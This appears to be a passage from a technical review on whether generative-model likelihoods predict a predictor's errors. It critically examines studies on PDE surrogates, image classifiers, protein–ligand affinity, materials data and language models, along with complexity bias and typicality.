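Raonić and colleagues compared the joint likelihood with four other scores from the same diffusion model. All four are computed along the path that takes an input and its prediction from clean data to noise. JDPath measures how quickly the model's score function changes along the path, JSFNS is the length of the sum of the score vectors, JSBDDM is the sum of JDPath and JSFNS, and JMSSM is the sum of the score vectors' lengths. Each cell gives the accuracy, then the AUROC for detecting large errors.

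| Experiment | Joint likelihood | JDPath | JSFNS | JSBDDM | JMSSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave equation | 0.855 / 0.936 | 0.864 / 0.912 | 0.862 / 0.916 | 0.865 / 0.913 | 0.892 / 0.946 |
| NS-PwC | 0.994 / 0.999 | 0.988 / 0.999 | 0.989 / 0.999 | 0.988 / 0.999 | 0.989 / 0.999 |
| NS-MIX | 0.947 / 0.992 | 0.788 / 0.918 | 0.786 / 0.886 | 0.788 / 0.913 | 0.788 / 0.891 |
| Humidity | 0.956 / 0.992 | 0.989 / 0.998 | 0.922 / 0.989 | 0.981 / 0.997 | 0.987 / 0.998 |
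| Brain tumours | 0.743 / 0.808 | 0.789 / 0.808 | 0.727 / 0.742 | 0.785 / 0.802 | 0.772 / 0.782 |
| Average | 0.899 / 0.945 | 0.884 / 0.927 | 0.857 / 0.906 | 0.881 / 0.925 | 0.886 / 0.923 |

The joint likelihood has the best average because of its result on NS-MIX. Without that experiment, its mean AUROC is 0.934 against 0.931 for JMSSM, and its mean accuracy is 0.887 against 0.910. JMSSM did better on the wave equation, three of the four other scores did better on humidity, and JDPath matched the joint likelihood's AUROC on the brain scans with higher accuracy. On the wave equation and the brain scans, the joint likelihood still missed the fewest large errors, and its lower accuracy came from false alarms. On humidity, it missed 4.6% of large errors, while the three better scores missed less than 1%.

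A classifier trained on 112 labelled test samples was much worse, with an average accuracy of 0.617. The joint likelihood outperformed dropout-based uncertainty on the wave equation.

### Where the input density failed

Every score in the table uses the joint distribution, so the table can't show whether adding the prediction helps. Raonić and colleagues tested this only on NS-MIX, where they plotted errors against the input likelihood and found no correlation. The sine-wave family had the highest input likelihoods, yet its errors were large. As with the fast wave, the inputs were familiar but the task was hard. These flows were part of the training data, but learning them accurately would have taken many more than the 18,000 training trajectories.

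Replacing the joint likelihood with the input density reduced accuracy on NS-MIX from 0.947 to 0.404 and raised the share of large errors missed from 2.4% to 52%. These figures imply that about 45% of the inputs the score passed had large errors, compared with about 30% of those it flagged, so trusting the flagged inputs instead would have been slightly better. The input-only versions of the four rival scores missed at least 97% of the large errors.

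The joint likelihood's AUROC of 0.992 mostly measures how well the score separates two of the six families, the sine waves and a smoother version of them, from the other four. Most of the large errors come from those two families, so the AUROC is weaker evidence of how well the score ranks errors within a family. Raonić and colleagues also set the likelihood and error thresholds using only the Gaussian vortices and shear layers. They excluded the sine waves, which were also training data, because the predictor's errors on them remained very large. Including them would have raised the error threshold, and many sine-wave predictions would have counted as acceptable.

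NS-MIX proves that the input density can fail badly, but not that it usually does. In the humidity experiment, the input density might have done just as well, because the input alone may reveal that a map shows an unfamiliar continent. Where errors come from unfamiliar inputs, the prediction may add little information.

The joint likelihood can fail in a different way, as it did on the brain scans. Most pixels in a tumour outline are background, so an empty outline is a very typical output. When Raonić and colleagues trained the diffusion model on unaltered scans, many of the predictions with the highest likelihoods had missed a tumour completely. Inputs classed as out-of-distribution even tended to have small errors. Replacing the background with weak random noise during training largely corrected this. The results in the table depend on that step, which requires knowing in advance which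 pixels are background.

The choice of which prediction to put into the density also matters. A predictor of fluid flow can jump directly to the final time or get there in several short steps, with different results. In the Navier–Stokes experiments, Raonić and colleagues measured the error of the stepwise prediction but averaged the likelihood scores of both. In a separate test with the smoother sine waves as training data, some samples with errors above 20% had passed when only the stepwise prediction's likelihood was used. Averaging gave a more cautious score because the direct predictions on those flows were poor.

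### When the output is a label

In these experiments the output is a whole field or image, so it can affect the joint density about as much as the input does. A class label is much smaller, and Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) argue in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* that it has almost no effect on the joint likelihood of an image.

Suppose a generative model gives the correct one of C classes a probability of at least 1 − δ. For this, it is enough that the correct label's log-likelihood exceeds that of every other label by

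log C + log((1 − δ)/δ).

For ten classes and δ = 0.00001, Fetaya and colleagues put this at about 6, which is correct for logarithms to base 10. In natural logarithms it is 13.8. Their model's NLL for an image from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is about 7,500 in natural logarithms. Detection depends on how much the NLL varies between images, which is far more than 14. A normal image with a wrong label therefore looks no more unusual than many correctly labelled images. Fetaya and colleagues plotted the likelihoods of test images with the correct label and with the most likely wrong one, and the two histograms were nearly the same.

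For the same reason, training for likelihood does little to make a model learn the labels. Fetaya and colleagues' basic model classified only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Giving the labels more weight in training raised this to 83.2% but made the likelihood slightly worse. The models did better on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits on black backgrounds, so the label explains much more of the image. To test this explanation, they replaced the black backgrounds with CIFAR-10 photographs. Classification stayed almost as accurate. But blends of two different digits, which had low likelihoods on the plain backgrounds, now had likelihoods at least as high as those of real images.

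Raonić and colleagues tried to give the label more weight by adding it to the image as a fourth colour channel, with the same value in all 1,024 pixels. Copying a label adds no information, so with an ideal density model the penalty for a wrong label would still be about 14. The encoding failed in practice. Accuracy and likelihood were unrelated across the ten classes, and the class with the highest accuracy had the lowest likelihood. Photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset had higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 images, which is an example of complexity bias.

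Their solution is to fill the label channel at random according to the classifier's probabilities. If the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, about 922 pixels carry the cat label and the other 102 carry different labels. The diffusion model saw only constant channels in training, so a mixed channel is very unusual and can lower the likelihood by much more than 14. With this encoding, accuracy rose roughly in line with likelihood across the ten classes. Trucks, which had only a tenth of the usual number of training images, had the lowest accuracy. Cats, with an accuracy below 60%, also had a low likelihood.

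This answers the objection only for uncertain predictions. If the classifier is confident and wrong, the channel is almost constant and the density model must again detect a wrong label on an ordinary image. Raonić and colleagues expect such cases to be rare and show examples in which the likelihood was still low, including a misclassified truck. But much of the signal now comes from the classifier's confidence, which a user can read directly without a diffusion model. Ten class averages also provide little information about which individual images the classifier gets wrong. The likelihoods of SVHN and CIFAR-10 images still overlapped. They separated clearly only when the comparison excluded CIFAR-10 images that the classifier was unsure about or had misclassified, and identifying the misclassified ones requires the true labels.

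The objection also applies to regression when the output is a single number, as it is for GEMS. A complex of 40 atoms has 117 free coordinates. If they varied like independent Gaussians, the input NLL would vary between complexes with a standard deviation of 7.6. A predicted affinity three standard deviations from its expected value would add only 4.5 to the total, which is well within that variation. For a predictor like GEMS, it would make more sense to examine −log q(ŷ(x) | x) separately than to add it to the input NLL.

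### The density of features

A predictor's features, or embeddings, often come from the last layer before the output. They are usually far fewer than the pixels, and training has adapted them to the task. In *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, Shao, Song and Ermon (2020) compared pixel and feature densities on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They trained a PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel from the previous ones, on the images, and fitted a mixture of 100 Gaussians to the classifier's features. They then checked whether each model's likelihoods differed between correctly and incorrectly classified test images.

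The two groups were almost indistinguishable with the PixelCNN but differed clearly with the mixture, which also detected mistakes better than two more flexible density models trained on the same features. Shao and colleagues support the comparison with p-values of 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ for the PixelCNN and 1.9 × 10⁻¹³ for the mixture, but p-values are poor measures of usefulness. If each test covered all 10,000 test images, these two would correspond to AUROCs of only about 0.53 and 0.55 for a classifier with 73% accuracy. The paper's curves of mistakes caught against false alarms are better evidence. On these, the mixture matched the classifier's own calibrated confidence for a Wide ResNet and did worse for a DenseNet, so for ordinary mistakes it offered no advantage over a score the classifier already provides.

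The density of the classifier's features was more useful on unfamiliar images. For SVHN, a mixture of 1,000 Gaussians on the DenseNet's features reached an AUROC of 0.957, compared with 0.806 for calibrated confidence. The PixelCNN scored 0.202, far below chance, because it gave most SVHN images higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-100 images.

Two papers from 2025 replace the mixture with a diffusion model and compute the likelihood with the probability-flow ODE. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this likelihood separates ImageNet photographs from four other datasets, using features from nine general-image networks. The mean AUROC was 0.952 with ViT, a vision transformer, and between 0.82 and 0.83 with three convolutional networks. DeiT, which has the same architecture as ViT but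 was trained differently, also reached only 0.83. MAE, which was trained without labels, reached 0.638. For the networks trained without labels, the choice of network mattered more than whether the score was a likelihood or a distance to the nearest training features.

Järve and colleagues used features from ResNet-18, a convolutional network. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the diffusion likelihood reached an AUROC of 0.873 on similar datasets and 0.917 on very different ones, close to the best existing methods. With a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it reached only 0.522 and 0.638, while a single Gaussian reached 0.709 and 0.772. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or poorly trained for 200 classes. Consistent with this, Ding and colleagues found that diffusion models that fit the features better also detected unfamiliar images better. A simple Gaussian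 takes under a minute to fit, so it is worth fitting one first and checking that the diffusion model improves on it.

Both papers measure how well feature density detects unfamiliar images, so they don't show whether it predicts errors, especially in regression. Feature density also can't reveal errors that occur because the predictor ignores a property that affects the true value. Two inputs that differ only in that property have the same features and therefore the same density.

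Features from a separate network avoid this dependence on the predictor. Some of the networks Ding and colleagues use were trained without labels, and their features can serve any predictor that works on the same kind of image. But the separate network has to suit the data. To detect tumours in tissue images, Ding and colleagues trained the diffusion model only on features of healthy tissue. The AUROC was 0.894 with features from Uni, a network trained on tissue images, but 0.613 with features from DINO, which was trained on ordinary photographs.

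## Testing whether low likelihood goes with large errors

Testing whether the NLL predicts errors requires labelled data, so that every test input has both an NLL and an error.

### A test procedure

The labelled inputs must be new to both models and should come from several populations, such as different protein families. Some populations should be unlike the training data, because a random sample from the training distribution contains few very unusual inputs. Inputs with extreme NLLs have to stay in the test even if they look like outliers, because these are the inputs where a warning matters most.

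The basic measure is the rank correlation between NLL and error, computed within each population and across all populations pooled. Which correlation matters depends on the use. Someone deciding whether to trust a predictor on a new protein family needs a score that separates families by error, while a chemist choosing between ligands for one protein needs one that ranks complexes within a family.

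Even a very good score may have a modest rank correlation with error size, because the size of a single error is partly random. Suppose errors are Gaussian with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for half the inputs and 1 for the other half, and that the NLL separates the two halves perfectly. An input from the worse half then has a larger absolute error than one from the better half with probability (2/π) arctan 2, or only about 0.70.

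A plot of error against the share of inputs kept is easier to interpret. To draw it, sort the inputs by NLL, keep those with the lowest values, and compute their mean error as the share kept grows. For the five complexes with NLLs of 1 to 5 and errors of 0.3, 0.2, 0.9, 0.6 and 1.5, the plot has these values:

| Share kept | Mean error, lowest NLLs kept | Mean error, smallest errors kept | Expected mean error, random choice |
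|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Rejecting the most unusual complex reduces the mean error from 0.70 to 0.50, the largest reduction possible from rejecting one complex. A user can weigh that reduction against the cost of measuring the rejected complex in a laboratory.

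The last step is to repeat the test with a trivial score, such as the number of atoms in a complex or words in a sentence. The NLL sums contributions from every coordinate or word, so it can vary with size alone. If size predicts errors equally well, the density model adds nothing. Rank correlations between NLL and error among inputs of similar size show whether the NLL contains information beyond size.

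### Binding affinities in withheld protein families

Graber and colleagues withheld seven protein families from training, which they defined using an existing grouping of binding pockets by structural similarity. The withheld sets range from 207 complexes of HSP82, a chaperone protein, to 2,714 of protein kinases. Two other test sets are closer to the training data: the random validation set and CASF2016, a standard benchmark of 285 complexes. Graber and colleagues removed complexes similar to those in CASF2016 from the training data to make the benchmark more independent. They did not restrict the ligands, so a withheld pocket may contain a type of ligand that also appears in the training data.

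The density model and the predictor are separate here, although both were trained on the same complexes. For GEMS, Graber and colleagues divided the complexes into five parts, trained five models, each without a different part, and averaged their predictions on the test sets.

Across eight of the nine test sets, the median log-likelihood correlated with R² at 0.750 and with the mean absolute error at −0.880. (R² is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the labels, so higher is better.) Predictions were therefore better on the datasets to which the diffusion model assigned higher likelihoods.

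Eight points leave much uncertainty about a correlation. The usual 95% interval uses Fisher's transformation, z = ½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n points, or 0.447 for n = 8. For the correlation with R², r = 0.750, z is 0.973 and its interval runs from 0.096 to 1.850, which corresponds to correlations from 0.10 to 0.95. For the correlation with absolute error, r = −0.880, the interval is −0.98 to −0.46. The link with R² could therefore be anything from very weak to nearly perfect, while the link with absolute error is at least moderate. These intervals also assume that the datasets are a random sample from a larger population, but two were chosen to be close to the training data and the others to be far from it.

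Graber and colleagues left out the ninth dataset, the carbonic anhydrases, because its likelihoods were misleading. The training data did not include this family, yet its complexes had higher likelihoods than the training complexes, which the paper attributes to complexity bias. The test therefore omits a known case where likelihood fails. A user with a new protein family could not exclude such a case, because they would have only the high likelihood to judge by.

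The effect on the correlation depends on how well GEMS predicted this family. Suppose the family's median log-likelihood were two standard deviations above the average of the other eight datasets. If its mean error were one standard deviation above their average, the correlation would weaken from −0.88 to −0.52 (95% interval −0.88 to 0.22). If it were one standard deviation below, the correlation would barely change, to −0.87.

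Another problem is that Graber and colleagues divide individual errors by the variance of the dataset's affinities. They do this to show how much GEMS improves on always predicting the mean, but that requires dividing by the standard deviation. If affinities are normally distributed with standard deviation s, always predicting the mean gives an average absolute error of 0.80s, which becomes 0.80/s when divided by the variance. Always predicting the mean therefore appears twice as good on a dataset with twice the standard deviation.

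This scaling could create part of the link between low likelihood and large errors. Suppose GEMS had a typical error of 1 on both a varied validation set with s = 2 and a withheld family with s = 1. The scaled error would be 0.25 on the validation set and 1 on the family, and R² would be about 0.75 and 0. If single families cover a narrower range of affinities than the validation set, scaled errors would rise as likelihood falls even if GEMS were equally accurate on both. The correlation with mean absolute error avoids this problem only if it uses unscaled errors. A new complex has no dataset variance to divide by, so a test for practical use should report errors in units of affinity or scale them by the spread of the training labels.

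Graber and colleagues also examined ligand size. Datasets whose ligands differed greatly in size from those in the training data generally had lower likelihoods. But the transporter proteins, which had by far the largest ligands and pockets, had intermediate likelihoods, and many other complexes with very large ligands had high ones. So size does not determine the likelihood. Size might still predict GEMS's errors as well as the likelihood does, and plotting error against atom count would be a simple way to check.

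### Why medians say little about single complexes

A correlation between dataset medians can be perfect even if the NLL ranks the complexes within every dataset in exactly the wrong order. Here is an invented example:

| Dataset | NLLs | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 |
| B | 2, 3, 4 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 |
| C | 3, 4, 5 | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 |

The datasets' median NLLs are 2, 3 and 4 and their median errors are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so the correlation between the medians is 1. The correlation between the NLLs and errors of individual complexes is −1 within each dataset and 0.32 over all nine complexes. A user who chose between complexes in dataset B by their NLL would do worse than one who chose at random.

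The three correlations are related by

r_all = r_between √(B_L B_e) + r_within √((1 − B_L)(1 − B_e)).

Here B_L is the share of the variance in NLL that lies between datasets, and B_e is the same share for the errors. The between-dataset correlation uses dataset means, weighted by dataset size, and the within-dataset correlation uses deviations from those means. In the example, B_L is 0.5 and B_e is 0.8, which gives 0.63 − 0.32, or 0.32 when calculated from the unrounded terms.

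Suppose that differences between protein families accounted for 30% of the variance in NLL and 10% of the variance in error. With a between-family correlation of 0.88 and no correlation within families, the correlation over all complexes would be only 0.15. The between-family correlation is higher because averaging over a family removes most of the variation that makes single errors hard to predict.

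In the protein–ligand study, likelihoods vary widely within datasets, and the datasets' distributions overlap. The spread was larger in datasets with more diverse ligands (correlation 0.832). For single complexes, Graber and colleagues plot error against log-likelihood and fit exponential curves, but they do not report rank correlations. Even the smallest withheld family, with 207 complexes, is large enough to estimate a rank correlation to within about 0.14, or somewhat less precisely if many of the complexes are near-duplicates.

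The likelihood distributions plotted by Graber and colleagues also omit many complexes, including 158 of the 391 transporter complexes. They removed outliers from each distribution before plotting, which may explain some of the omissions. The omitted complexes could be the most informative ones for testing whether low likelihood goes with large errors.

### Materials data and four types of predictor

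Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in materials science, with errors for individual predictions, in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*. They used four materials datasets and one synthetic dataset, each with four types of predictor: random forests, support vector regression, neural networks and linear regression. Their density model, a kernel density estimate, uses only the training inputs, so it is separate from the predictors. For some datasets, however, they first selected the input features most relevant to the property being predicted, so the density depended indirectly on the labels.

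Their score is d = 1 − q(x)/q_max, where q_max is the highest density at any training input. It ranks inputs in the same order as the NLL. The bumps in their density estimate have a limited width, so any input too far from all the training data has a density of exactly zero, and the score cannot rank these inputs against one another because they all have d = 1.

Schultz and colleagues obtained unfamiliar test inputs by grouping each dataset into two or three clusters and withholding one cluster at a time. They combined the predictions on these withheld clusters with predictions from ordinary random splits. They counted an error as small if it was below the mean absolute deviation of the training labels, which is the average error from always predicting the labels' mean. Unlike the variance of a test set, this threshold is available before the predictor is used.

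Schultz and colleagues measured how well low d identified small errors by the area under the *precision–recall curve*. Precision is the share of accepted predictions that have small errors, and recall is the share of small-error predictions that are accepted. A random score has an expected area about equal to the share of all predictions that have small errors. The table gives the range of areas across the four predictors. For the last column, they grouped predictions with similar d into bins and classified each bin by its root-mean-square error.

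| Dataset | Share of small errors | Area for single predictions | Area for bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of impurities in metals | 0.48–0.59 | 0.90–0.96 | 1.00 |
| Embrittlement of irradiated steel | 0.63–0.74 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Synthetic data | 0.64–0.75 | 0.95–0.98 | 1.00 |
| Strength of steel | 0.45–0.64 | 0.62–0.83 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Superconductors | 0.43–0.62 | 0.61–0.79 | 0.78–1.00 |

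For single predictions, density did better than a random score in all 20 combinations, but the improvement ranged from 0.48 for one predictor of diffusion to only 0.08 for one predictor of superconductors. One would expect the near-perfect results for bins if density tracks the typical error and averaging removes chance variation. They are little evidence of how reliable a single accepted prediction is. Schultz and colleagues warn that choosing the best threshold for a small number of bins can overfit.

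They also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, at the threshold that maximizes it. It was above 0.7 in 18 of the 20 combinations for single predictions, which they consider good. But accepting every prediction gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of small errors, so F1 exceeds 0.7 whenever that share is above 54%. In seven of the 20 combinations, including three of the four for superconductors, the best threshold accepted essentially every prediction, so a user who followed it would receive no warnings.

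How well density worked also depended on which errors counted as large. For a random forest on the synthetic data, the best density threshold had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.86. When Schultz and colleagues lowered the limit for a small error to a quarter of its original value, precision rose to 0.97 and recall fell to 0.73. At a hundredth of the original value, precision was only 0.19. Density could identify predictions worse than guessing the mean, but not the extremely accurate ones.

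Schultz and colleagues also made the method fail on purpose. After they shuffled the labels, the predictor was worse than guessing the mean at every density, so a high density did not indicate a good prediction. In another experiment, they changed the synthetic data so that it no longer formed distinct clusters. Errors in the most unusual bin were then too small for it to count as unreliable. Schultz and colleagues attribute this to a failure to create unfamiliar test inputs. This experiment also suggests that the main results depend partly on differences between clusters, much as the protein–ligand correlations depend on differences between families. On the diffusion data, using 75 to 1,000 input features instead of 50 or fewer reduced F1 by about 0.09.

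*Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (Jacobs, Schultz and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to random forests for 33 materials properties. The method classified inputs as reliable or unreliable with over 80% accuracy for 30 of the properties and over 90% for 20. As with the bins above, an input's correct class depended on the average error of a group of inputs with similar densities, so an input correctly classified as reliable could still have a large error. Accuracy also depends on how common each class is. If 80% of inputs were reliable, labelling all of them reliable would be 80% accurate.

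In the same paper, Jacobs and colleagues screened about 19.1 million possible compositions of perovskite oxides, a class of materials used in fuel cells. The density threshold for stability predictions rejected 49% of them, including 38% of the 1.35 million predicted to be stable enough. Without measurements of the rejected materials, we cannot tell how many of those predictions were wrong.

### Language models

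For text, a language model can serve as the density model. It gives each *token* (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the preceding text. The NLL of a sentence is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 make more errors on improbable text. They estimated probabilities with GPT-2, an earlier model, so the density model was separate from the predictors. The tasks included reversing the order of words and decoding a cipher that shifts each letter by a fixed number of places. A simple rule determines the one correct answer in each task, so the probability of the text should not, in principle, affect accuracy.

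They took 100 sentences from a news site as the high-probability set. Replacing some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length gave a medium-probability set, and shuffling the words of those sentences gave a low-probability set. GPT-4's accuracy differed considerably between the high and low sets:

| Task | Text whose probability varies | Accuracy, high probability | Accuracy, low probability |
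|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Correct output | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a sequence of words | Correct output | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding with a 13-place shift | Input | 21% | 11% |

The effects were larger for the probability of the correct output, which a user does not know in advance, than for the probability of the input. GPT-3.5 showed no significant effect of input probability in the encoding task. With 100 sentences per set, the 95% interval for GPT-4's difference of 10 percentage points runs from about 0 to 20. The comparison is also between very different groups, news sentences and scrambled words, so it does not show that the NLL can rank ordinary sentences by how likely GPT-4 is to get them wrong.

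Using the model's own answer instead of the correct one does not solve the problem. In one example from McCoy and colleagues, the correct decoding was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The answer is fluent English, so its probability alone may be of little use for detecting the error. The joint likelihood of the input and answer would help only if the density model could decode the cipher well enough to detect the mismatch.

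The rarity of the task mattered too. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the sentences for shifts of 1, 3 and 13 places, the most common in internet text, but less than 3% for every other shift. McCoy and colleagues found that a shift of 13 is over 100 times as common as a shift of 12. If the probabilities of the two instructions differed by a factor of 100, their NLLs would differ by 4.6. That is small compared with the variation between sentences, so a change of shift that makes nearly every answer wrong could easily go undetected in the NLL of the whole prompt.

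A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), repeated the analysis with o1, an OpenAI model trained specifically to reason. On many of the tasks, o1 was much more accurate than the earlier models, but it showed the same kind of sensitivity to probability. These models are now old, so their accuracies are a poor guide to those of current models.

*From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2025) tests whether a language model's individual errors can be predicted before it answers. The models classified expressions as literal or figurative in five datasets of idioms, metaphors and metonymy (such as "Washington" for the US government). The likelihoods came from the model under test rather than a separate density model, so the results may not carry over to predicting one model's errors from another's likelihood.

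Mi and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict errors from the mean log-likelihood of the input. For several of the larger models, the classifiers had an F1 of 0 on the idiom and metaphor datasets, meaning they didn't correctly flag a single error. Likelihood and error could still be related, because when errors are rare, a classifier's scores may never reach the threshold for flagging one, even if they rank the inputs better than chance. Rank correlation or AUROC would show whether they do.

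The classifiers did better on every dataset when they also received measures of how probability varied within the sentence, such as the highest surprisal (the negative log-probability of a token) and the model's uncertainty about the next token. A sentence with one very surprising word can have the same mean log-likelihood as one in which every word is slightly unusual. But the classifiers learned from labelled examples of the model's errors and could combine the measures in whatever way best predicted those errors, so their success does not show that errors rise steadily with the negative log-likelihood.

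## Inputs that receive high likelihood and are still predicted badly

A correlation over many datasets can hide groups of inputs whose NLL is far too low. The best-known group is simple inputs, which receive high likelihoods even when they look nothing like the training data. Graber and colleagues attribute the misleading likelihoods of the carbonic anhydrases to this complexity bias.

### Simple images with high likelihoods

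Nalisnick and colleagues reported this problem in 2018 for Glow, a *normalizing flow*. A flow is an invertible network that turns an image into Gaussian noise and computes the image's density from the density of the noise and the change in volume under that mapping. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which shows animals and vehicles, and tested it on the house numbers of SVHN. The average NLL, in natural logarithms, was about 7,380 for new CIFAR-10 images and 5,090 for house numbers, so the house numbers received higher likelihood on average. A CIFAR-10 classifier gets every house number wrong, because none of its ten classes applies.

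A flow trained on CIFAR-10 gave images of house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. Averaging five flows did not fix this, and two other types of density model had the same problem. A flow trained on house numbers, however, did not give CIFAR-10 images higher likelihoods than house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues argue that SVHN gets a higher likelihood because it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with similar average pixel values but less variance. If the density model is a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, inputs with mean 0 and variance s² have an average NLL d(1 − s²)/2 below that of the training data. With 3,072 dimensions and a variance of 0.8, roughly the ratio of SVHN's variance to CIFAR-10's in two of the three colour channels, the difference is 307, but the observed gap is about 2,290. Even the most likely point of a Gaussian fitted to the training data has an NLL only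 d/2, or 1,536, below the training average, so low variance cannot be the whole explanation.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, tested the effect of complexity by averaging random-noise images over larger and larger blocks of pixels, until each image was a single colour. The log-likelihood rose at every step, although none of the images resembled the training data. They also measured each image's complexity by its file size after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between file size and log-likelihood across a dozen datasets was below −0.9, so ordering the images from smallest file to largest would give almost the same ranking as ordering them from highest likelihood to lowest.

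Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found one reason flows can assign high likelihood to images unlike their training data. Each layer of the flows they studied predicts some of the pixels from the others, and the likelihood is high when these predictions are accurate. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a flow can predict a pixel well without recognizing what the image shows. A flow trained on pictures of clothing predicted the pixels of handwritten digits just as easily. Flows can separate two datasets when trained explicitly to do so, but ordinary likelihood training does little to encourage this. Narrowing the networks inside each layer, which makes such general-purpose prediction harder, improved detection of unfamiliar images.

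Low complexity can raise the likelihood even if the density model is perfect. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from an identity by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. If r is the distribution of the unfamiliar inputs, then

mean NLL under r − mean NLL under p = H(r) − H(p) + KL(r‖q) − KL(p‖q).

H is the entropy, which is low for simple, predictable data. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly q fits a distribution and is never negative. For a perfect model, KL(p‖q) is zero, but a low enough H(r) can still make the right-hand side negative. In the Gaussian example, the entropy difference is −343 and KL(r‖q) is 36, which gives −307 again.

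This cannot fully explain the house numbers. If CIFAR-10's distribution contains no house numbers, a perfect model would give them a density of zero. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) shows how a model can fit its training data almost perfectly and still give a high density to inputs it would never generate. Its example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. One fits the data and is shaped like a pancake, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a tiny ε in the third. The other has weight δ in the mixture, lies far away, and is shaped like a needle, with standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in the other two.

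The density at the centre of the needle is about δσ/ε times that at the centre of the pancake. With σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁹, the needle's density is 1,000 times higher, yet only one sample in a million comes from it. The needle raises the average training NLL by only −log(1 − δ), or 0.000001, so removing it would barely lower the training loss. Consistent with this account, a flow that Kamkari and colleagues trained on clothing gave digits higher likelihoods than its own generated images. Kirichenko and colleagues' finding about neighbouring pixels explains, at least for flows, why such regions should contain digits or house numbers, which the geometry doesn't explain.

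Diffusion models have the same bias. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) traces it to the part of the likelihood that comes from low noise levels. In Kamkari and colleagues' experiments, the likelihood of a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.064 for detecting house numbers, almost the same as a flow's 0.063.

The bias seems to be much rarer in tabular data. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, compared a flow's likelihood with 13 other detectors on 47 tabular datasets. The likelihood had the best mean AUROC, 0.858. They attribute this to tabular data having fewer dimensions, usually under 100, and weaker correlations between features. However, they count a failure only if most other detectors do clearly better. They didn't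 count one dataset where the likelihood's AUROC was below 0.5, because most of the other detectors were also below 0.5. Someone who relies on the NLL for warnings would still be misled on that dataset.

### Carbonic anhydrases and the size of a complex

The carbonic anhydrases suggest that molecular data can have the bias too. Their ligands have noticeably fewer atoms than those in the training data or in any other withheld family. Their pockets are also small, because Graber and colleagues include only amino acids within 5 Å of the ligand. These small sizes don't establish whether GEMS also predicts this family badly.

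Part of the effect may come from the choice of units. Switching from ångströms to nanometres lowers the NLL by about 6.9 per atom, which favours large complexes. If a typical carbonic anhydrase complex had 15 fewer atoms than a typical training complex, the switch would raise its NLL by 104 relative to the training complex.

Graber and colleagues do not normalize for the number of atoms. Their log-density is a total over all atoms, corrected only for the three coordinates lost by fixing the centre of mass. They rescale the log-likelihoods in their plots to run from −1 to 0, but they use the same limits for every dataset, so the order doesn't change. The vectors for atom types add a second arbitrary scale, because doubling every entry would raise the NLL by k log 2 per atom, where k is the number of entries in each vector.

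Dividing the NLL by the number of free coordinates would keep the choice of length unit from changing the ranking, because a new unit would then shift every complex by the same amount. But one strange group of atoms would hardly affect the average of a large complex. It might be better to rank each complex only against training complexes with the same number of atoms. Neither correction makes the NLL independent of all choices of coordinates. Describing molecules by bond lengths and angles instead of positions could still reorder complexes of equal size, even with a perfect density model.

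### Likely points and typical samples

In high dimensions, the most likely point of a distribution can be very unlike its samples. The density of a standard Gaussian is highest at the origin. In 100 dimensions, the squared distance of a sample from the origin is a sum of 100 terms that each average 1, so most samples lie about 10 units away. The chance of a sample landing within 5 units is about 10⁻¹⁵. The NLL at the origin is 50 lower than that of an average sample, or seven standard deviations. A threshold that flags only high NLLs would therefore accept the origin and rank it as the most normal input possible. Nalisnick and colleagues found a similar effect in images, where constant images, such as a plain grey one, had the highest likelihoods of all.

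The *typical set* is the region that contains almost all the samples. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggests that unfamiliar images can have high density but lie outside this set. The paper's test compares a batch's mean NLL with the typical NLL, L_typ, which is the mean under the training distribution. It flags the batch if the difference is large in either direction.

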